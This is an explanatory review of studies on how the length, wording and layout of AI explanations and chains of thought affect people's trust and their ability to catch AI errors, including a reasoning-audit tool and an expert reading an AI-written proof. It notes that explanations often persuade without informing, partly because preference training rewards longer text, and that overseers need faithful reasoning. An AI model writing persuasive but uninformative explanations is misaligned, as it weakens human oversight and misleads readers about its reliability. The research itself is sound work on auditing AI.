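*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the two effects separately. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people each read an AI's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The shortest replies had a median of nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. The researchers had the models write confident, moderately confident and doubtful versions at each length.

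Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. There was strong evidence that long explanations raised confidence more than short ones. The data were 25 times as likely if this was true as if length made no difference.

Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination by how often a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data moderately favoured the hypothesis that length made no difference. The confident and doubtful wording probably pulled both scores towards 0.5, because the researchers assigned it regardless of whether the answer was right.

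Readers judged answers more accurately when an explanation's wording matched the model's confidence. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which low-confidence answers had doubtful wording and high-confidence answers had confident wording. Readers' discrimination improved significantly, so a few accurate words of doubt helped them more than an extra paragraph of reasons.

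The participants could rarely check the AI's reasons. On the exam questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the AI. The experiment therefore shows how length affects people who lack the knowledge to audit an explanation. It also used short questions and models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models write persuasive explanations partly because developers train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) saw a similar preference when they asked people which of two AI responses they trusted more. Many chose the objectively worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

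### Catching errors in short and long explanations

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested error detection more directly. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI responses to critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Each response had an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and seven of the conclusions were wrong. The researchers sorted the responses into three groups by length, from 42 to 150 words, and estimated these rates:

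| Length | Wrong responses caught | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

Participants rejected short responses about as often when they were correct as when they were wrong, which is no better than chance. They did best on both measures with medium-length responses. But there were only seven wrong responses across the three length groups, an average of just over two per group, so one unusually easy or hard question could have produced the pattern. Friedman and colleagues also used each response at the length the model wrote it, instead of writing each one at three lengths.

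The planted errors were unusual too. The researchers changed only the conclusion and left the analysis intact, so a careful reader could see that the two contradicted each other. Finding a faulty step in the middle of an argument is a different task. Also, even the "long" responses were much shorter than most reasoning models' chains of thought.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used full chains of thought. High-school graduates judged AI answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems. The AI had got half of the problems wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

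| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts persuade people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this less strongly than the conclusion implies. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people tell them apart as well as the arguments for and against did. The summary slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance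 of wrong ones. The one-sided arguments fit the conclusion best, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

For an auditor, the main problem is the third column. Even with arguments on both sides, participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

The best length may depend on what the reader already knows. Participants who said they knew the answer judged correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 79% with a summary, but only 64% with the full reasoning. Those who thought they could solve the problem given more time judged correctly 52% of the time with the summary and 62% with the full reasoning. These subgroups are small and based on participants' own reports.

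Participants judged answers less accurately when they called the full reasoning helpful than when they called it unhelpful. When they called it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

An explanation can help a reader catch errors if following it takes much less effort than solving the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). They measured overreliance, the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept.

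The participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the error.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 × 50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how much effort the path saves. For example, following the path might take eight seconds instead of ten in a small maze, but twenty seconds instead of two minutes in a large one, which makes checking worthwhile.

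Another group received the same path in words, such as "left, up, right, up", with one word for each step. The written path contained everything a reader needed, but people who saw it accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, because they had to match each word to a place in the maze.

The researchers also made the errors more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but that is a very small group, and the colouring required a program that had already located the error. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer.

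Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer. They reviewed 29 tests from earlier studies. A person and an AI together did better than either did alone in all five tests where the explanation allowed verification, and in three of the other 24. In those three, an answer with a confidence score and no explanation had the same benefit. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

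Researchers have compared a highlighted maze path to the certificates of NP problems, which may be hard to find but are quick to check. As with those certificates, a failed check doesn't rule out the answer. An invalid path shows that the AI's argument is wrong, but there may still be a valid path to the same exit.

Fok and Weld's argument also implies that a longer explanation is sometimes necessary. Suppose an AI is asked which of three exits is closest. A path to the AI's chosen exit is easy to follow, but it doesn't show that the other exits are further away. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, although the explanation would be about three times as long. Even then, the reader would have to trust that the AI had not drawn needlessly long paths to the other two.

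An explanation can let readers verify an AI's answer without being faithful, that is, without describing how the AI actually found the answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. But an overseer who reads a chain of thought to learn whether a hint influenced the model also needs it to be faithful.

### More recent evidence

Later studies of language models have mostly found that explanations can raise trust without helping people find errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since a source gives the reader something to check.

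*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for checking an AI's answers about a document. People who received an AI-written explanation trusted the AI more and missed more of its errors than people who had only the document. People whose tool gave supporting information without recommending a decision relied on the AI less, and tended to trust it too little.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations of a language model's plans made no significant difference to how much people trusted the model. The researchers concluded that the correctness of the plans was a key influence on trust.

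### The same reasoning in a different layout

A developer can make an explanation easier to check without shortening it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, each with four to seven steps. One group read plain text. The other groups saw the same reasoning as highlighted steps, simple code or a graph, with the question and a summary of its key numbers always in view.

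One of the problems asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. In a graph, the 5-foot width and 10-foot length would both connect to the area of 50 square feet, so a reader could see which numbers each result depends on.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
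| Simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text, while the differences in time were not significant. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% for verdicts. The second column is better evidence because rejecting a solution doesn't identify its faulty step. The displays differed from plain text in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which feature helped. Keeping the question in view may have helped by giving readers less to look up, as with full names in code.

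Chains of thought can have more than a hundred steps. For *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Chen, Sritharan and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find errors in one. The users complained that such texts were long, repetitive and hard to hold in mind. They also had trouble connecting conclusions to premises, partly because the model went back to correct itself, and one complained of "abrupt jumps" between steps. Shortening the text by cutting repetition would address the complaints about length, but cutting steps would make the connections even harder to follow.

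The researchers then built ReasonDiag, an interface that marks possible errors and shows how they spread:

1. A language model splits the text into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim and identifies the earlier sentences each one depends on.
2. A fact-checking tool searches the web for evidence about factual claims.
3. A language model translates logical steps into formulas, and a solver tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises.
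4. The interface shows the whole text as a row of circles, with red arcs from suspected errors to the later steps that rely on them. The reader can open a summary of each section, trace a step back to its premises or read the original sentences.

In one test, a mathematics student started from the final answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction error. The question required borrowing one from the thousands, but the model had not reduced that digit. Another user traced a wrong answer about baseball to a statistic that the model had first marked as uncertain and later repeated as fact, so a reader who saw only the later sentence would not have known that the statistic was uncertain.

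ReasonDiag's detector caught an average of 80% of the errors in 13 chains of thought with 1,171 checkable sentences, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. At ReasonDiag's average rates, a reader would have to examine about 260 flagged sentences to find 80 errors. Almost half of the false alarms arose when the detector misjudged an early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it, so a reader who dismisses one flag can sometimes dismiss many others.

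Sixteen people tried the ReasonDiag interface and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Some found the display hard to read when many links crossed. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors the participants found, so it doesn't establish that ReasonDiag improves auditing. Zhou and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a graph can help, but the reasoning in that experiment was much shorter.

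### An expert reads an AI's proof

Expert readers can also find an AI's argument too much work to check. In the blog post *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving a solution to an open problem they had posed publicly in 2015. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, had obtained it from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the first attempt, after the model ran for nearly an hour.

The proof was more than seven pages long. It seemed well written, but it introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. Although the problem was in the researcher's field, the researcher struggled to keep the notation in mind or see why the proof worked. Both colleagues asked the AI to look for faults, and it found none. Mostly because of these repeated checks, the researcher came to believe that the proof was probably correct, but still didn't understand it.

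The researcher decided that proving the result again would be easier than working through the AI's proof. The new proof was two pages long and gave a slightly stronger result. In the maze experiments, people had a reason to check the AI's path when checking took less effort than solving the maze, but here an expert judged that checking would take more effort.

This is one person's experience, and the comparison is biased towards the new proof. People usually find their own proofs easier to remember than someone else's, as the post acknowledges, and the researcher already knew which answer to aim for. The work still took long enough to delay other projects, and the researcher doubts there are enough mathematicians to do the same for a large number of AI-written proofs.
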